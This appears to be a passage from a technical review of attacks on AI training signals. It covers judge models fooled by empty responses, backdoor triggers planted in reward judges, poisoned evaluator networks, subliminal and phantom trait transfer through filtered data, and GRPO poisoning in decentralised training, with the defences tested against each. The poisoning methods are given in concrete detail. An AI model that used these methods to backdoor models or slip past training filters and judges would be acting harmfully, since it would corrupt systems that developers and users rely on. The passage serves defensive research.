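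The most effective fix was more training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined data. The new judges rejected nearly all the empty responses and remained about 94–95% accurate on a standard test of judging. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judges had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. However, those ten responses were fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues also found new responses by searching for phrases with similar meanings, such as "mental process", which fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of arithmetic questions. An adaptive test would search for phrases that fool the repaired judge, or train a model against it.

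Attackers also have more elaborate methods. The survey describes JudgeDeceiver, which uses optimisation to find text that steers a judge's verdict, and the Emoji Attack, which inserts emojis inside words. The emojis split the words into unfamiliar tokens, so the judge fails to recognise harmful content.

### A backdoor in the judge

An attacker who can alter the judge's training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to score answers from 1 to 5, and to give a 5 to any answer containing a trigger. The trigger was a rare word such as "cf", or a less noticeable pattern of grammar or style. They then trained the attacker's chatbot to include the trigger in everything it wrote.

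Tong and colleagues compared three attackers. The first can only publish text on the web and hope that the developer collects it. To imitate this attacker, they added the trigger to randomly collected examples that already had the top score, without changing any scores. The second is an annotator who also sets the scores, and the third and strongest controls the whole training set or uploads a finished judge for others to download. The web attacker raised its chatbot's score by 20%, and the strongest attacker raised it from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Poisoning 1% of the data with a single-token trigger tripled the score. With 10% poisoned, a judge that ranks documents for a search system put the attacker's document first 97% of the time. A judge that screens for toxic prompts let them through 89% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 83% according to its introduction.

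The web attacker is the hardest to filter out. Every example it poisons has a score that an honest rater would give, so removing mislabelled examples would not help.

The proposed fix is to average the parameters of two judges, one trained to score single answers and the other to compare pairs. Tong and colleagues report that this reduced the attack's success to nearly zero while keeping the judge accurate, even though both judges had backdoors. But averaging is linear, so someone who uploads a judge's parameters and expects the developer to average them could in principle make the malicious change large enough to survive, just as a single hostile device can control an average of updates.

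### Combining scores from several evaluators

Some decentralised networks pay strangers to run language models and pay other participants to run small models that score the outputs. Tian and colleagues' reputation scores for such evaluators can reward a persistent liar. The researchers also tested the median and the trimmed mean, using five evaluators that measure how similar an output is to a reference answer. The outputs came from five language models answering 200 questions and summarising 200 news articles. They checked the evaluators by counting how many words each output shared with the reference.

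One evaluator was so badly suited to the task that its scores correlated at −0.49 with this check. Though honest, it was almost as harmful to the network as an attacker. Averaging all five evaluators gave a correlation of 0.58. The median raised this to 0.75, about the same as the best single evaluator, and the trimmed mean reached 0.73. There was no attacker in this test, and the network was not told which evaluator was faulty. The other four evaluators' errors were evidently different enough for the median to help, or too small to matter. Evaluators in a live network would face a harder task because they would usually have no reference answer.

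In the attack tests, 80% of the evaluators were hostile, far more than any robust rule is guaranteed to withstand. The table shows the change in average payment to the participants who run the language models.

| What hostile evaluators do | Mean | Median and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% |
| Add random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
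| Make occasional large errors in either direction | −2.2% | −0.8% |

The median did worse than the mean when all the attackers pushed the same way. With four of the five evaluators hostile and three scoring each output, at least two of the three scores were hostile, so hostile scores decided the median. The mean gave the honest evaluator some weight whenever the network selected it. The trimmed mean matched the median because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one. Reputation weights performed almost the same as the plain mean.

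The small changes in the last two rows are weak evidence of robustness. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average over 5,000 rounds, even if many individual payments are wrong. All four attacks were also fixed in advance, and none of the evaluators was a large language model that a cleverly worded output could fool.

### Traits that pass through a content filter

A filter can remove all the unwanted content it checks for in AI-written data and still let an unwanted trait through. Cloud and colleagues showed this in a 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They trained a "student" model on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named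 the teacher's.

The effect was strongest when teacher and student started from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that a model's internal links between words and numbers are partly accidental. Raising the probability of "owl" also slightly raises the probability of certain numbers, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl" through the same links. A different base model has different accidental links, so the same numbers don't have the same effect. In another account, the signal lies in a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different digits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that leaving those positions out of training removes the effect. But a defender would need to compare the data with what other versions of the teacher would have written to find them.

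A single sequence can't reveal the trait. Suppose the trait raises the frequency of one number from 10% to 10.5%. It would then appear about 27,090 times in a dataset of 258,000 numbers instead of 25,800, a difference of more than eight standard deviations. A defender with clean data from the same teacher could detect the change, but could not remove it by deleting suspicious examples, because no individual example is suspicious. The small coordinated shifts that defeated Krum were hard to filter for the same reason.

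### How robust is the effect?

Later work disagreed about when the trait transfers. Nief and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W_0 alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

W = W_0 + (α/r) · BA

Here α is a constant, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at medium ranks and did not transfer with full fine-tuning, so they called the transfer an artefact of LoRA.

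*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate for all ranks, and low ranks need a larger one. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. The paper reports each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a typical developer may see weaker transfer.

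Surprisingly, measures that usually keep a model close to its starting point made the transfer stronger. Penalising large weight changes raised transfer in high-rank students to the level seen at much lower ranks, as did training on more distinct examples. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times was far less effective. The proposed explanation is that a student with little freedom can't memorise thousands of sequences, and adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit them. For a data filter, this means that a dataset that was harmless in one training run may not be harmless in another.

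Nief and colleagues' finding that the trait depends on context has held up better. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation) for the student. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, 19.9% under a prompt naming ChatGPT and 12.9% under an empty one. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. A developer who tested the student under a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

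There are also limits on what can transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that instructing the teacher with a prompt worked for only one of four models, and failed for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans". The paper then introduced a stronger method. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which learned capabilities and backdoors transferred.

### Ordinary text and genuine preferences

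*Phantom Transfer* replaced the numbers with ordinary answers. The teacher was told to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to write concisely. It then answered 52,000 everyday requests, and about 100 search patterns and a judge model removed anything that seemed to refer to the target or favour it. The admiration still transferred to students built on different base models, which mostly does not happen in subliminal learning. When the target was Ronald Reagan, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named him as its favourite in 96% of tests after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, compared with 0% after training on clean answers. For Gemma 4 the figure was only 6%.

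Feng and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for this transfer between models: the text still contained faint clues. An example in *Phantom Transfer* supports this. The pro-British teacher listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and a paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". If such clues carry the attitude, the data never fully passed a content filter in the way that number sequences do. The poison is still hard to detect in practice, because a classifier trained on examples of it chose the right category out of five only about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.

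An attacker can also influence a model without writing anything. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an existing preference dataset. Let π be a model, s a system prompt such as "You really love owls", p the user's request, and r⁺ and r⁻ the preferred and rejected answers. Each pair gets the score

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

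The first bracket measures how much the model favours the preferred answer when told to love owls, and the second how much it favours that answer without that instruction. If the brackets are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is 0.5. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores. A student trained on these pairs with DPO learns to love owls, although every answer and label is genuine. Raising DPO's constant β, which holds the student closer to its starting point, strengthened the effect here too.

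Checking the remaining pairs for false labels can't stop this attack, because it works through the choice of which pairs to remove. A judge model that developers use to filter pairs may pass on its own leanings in much the same way, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. An attacker then has no labels to flip, and a response that only says "Solution" earns no reward. But simple programs reject many correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a rule-based checker was right on 67% of ordinary cases, compared with about 95% for the best judge models. This gap explains why some developers use a judge even when they have the correct answer.

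A checkable reward covers only what the program checks. Sanderson and colleagues exclude one case from their argument that these rewards resist preference poisoning, namely training in which untrusted machines write the responses. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked this kind of training. Several machines answer the same or different problems, share their responses as text, and each train a model on the whole collection. The method they used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the responses to each problem by giving response i the advantage

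A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training then makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The attacker submits correct solutions with something harmful added. Suppose the attacker wrote three of the 12 responses to a problem. All three are correct but begin with "All hail to the thief". Of the nine responses from honest machines, three are correct and six are wrong. Every correct response has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The phrase appears in half of the rewarded responses and in none of the penalised ones, so training makes it more likely. Once honest machines start to copy the phrase, it appears in even more of the rewarded responses.

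An attacker that supplies all the responses to a problem can't make every one correct, because equal rewards would give no response an advantage. If a share p of the responses is poisoned and correct and the rest are wrong, each poisoned response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and their combined weight is proportional to

p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p))

The weight is highest at p = 0.5, so the attacker should fill half the group with nonsense. At p = 0.2 it is still 80% of the maximum.

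In the experiments, one of four machines was hostile and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 training steps, honest models included the phrase in nearly all their responses. An attack that taught them that 2 + 2 = 5 succeeded about 90% of the time, and one that made their programs load the attacker's software library succeeded more than half the time. A fourth attack more than doubled response length, which would make the model costlier to run. Withholding the correct answers from the machines did not help, because the attacker could generate several solutions and use the most common answer.

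Filtering out responses with unusual rewards would be a mistake in this setting, because correct responses are rare early in training and the model most needs to learn from them. Blagoev and colleagues tested two other filters. In one, which requires all machines to run the same model, each machine checks whether every token in a response was among the 50 that the model considered most likely at that point. This check takes little compute, and it stopped the added phrase and the malicious library. It did not stop the false sum or the long responses. "5" is probably a plausible enough token after "2 + 2 =", and the model had written the long responses itself.

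The other filter was a judge model with 14 billion parameters, whose verdict of 0 or 1 multiplied the checkable reward. A response had to pass both the program and the judge, so an empty response that fooled the judge earned nothing. The judge stopped the phrase and the library, and the models gradually unlearned the false sum after about 50 steps. In a separate test, the judge accepted less than 4% of the poisoned responses but also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. When it gave a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted 95% of the good solutions and 86% of the solutions with the added phrase. None of the attacks tried to fool the judge, though Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker would. Long but correct responses got past both filters, and they suggest limiting the length of responses for each task.

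Repeating the computation, as *DRACO* does for gradients, would be a stricter check. If every machine runs the same model with exactly reproducible arithmetic and publishes the random seed behind each response, any other machine can regenerate the response and compare the two. The network would also have to assign the seeds. Otherwise, the attacker could still produce long responses as it did before, by sampling 80 for each problem and submitting the longest correct one.
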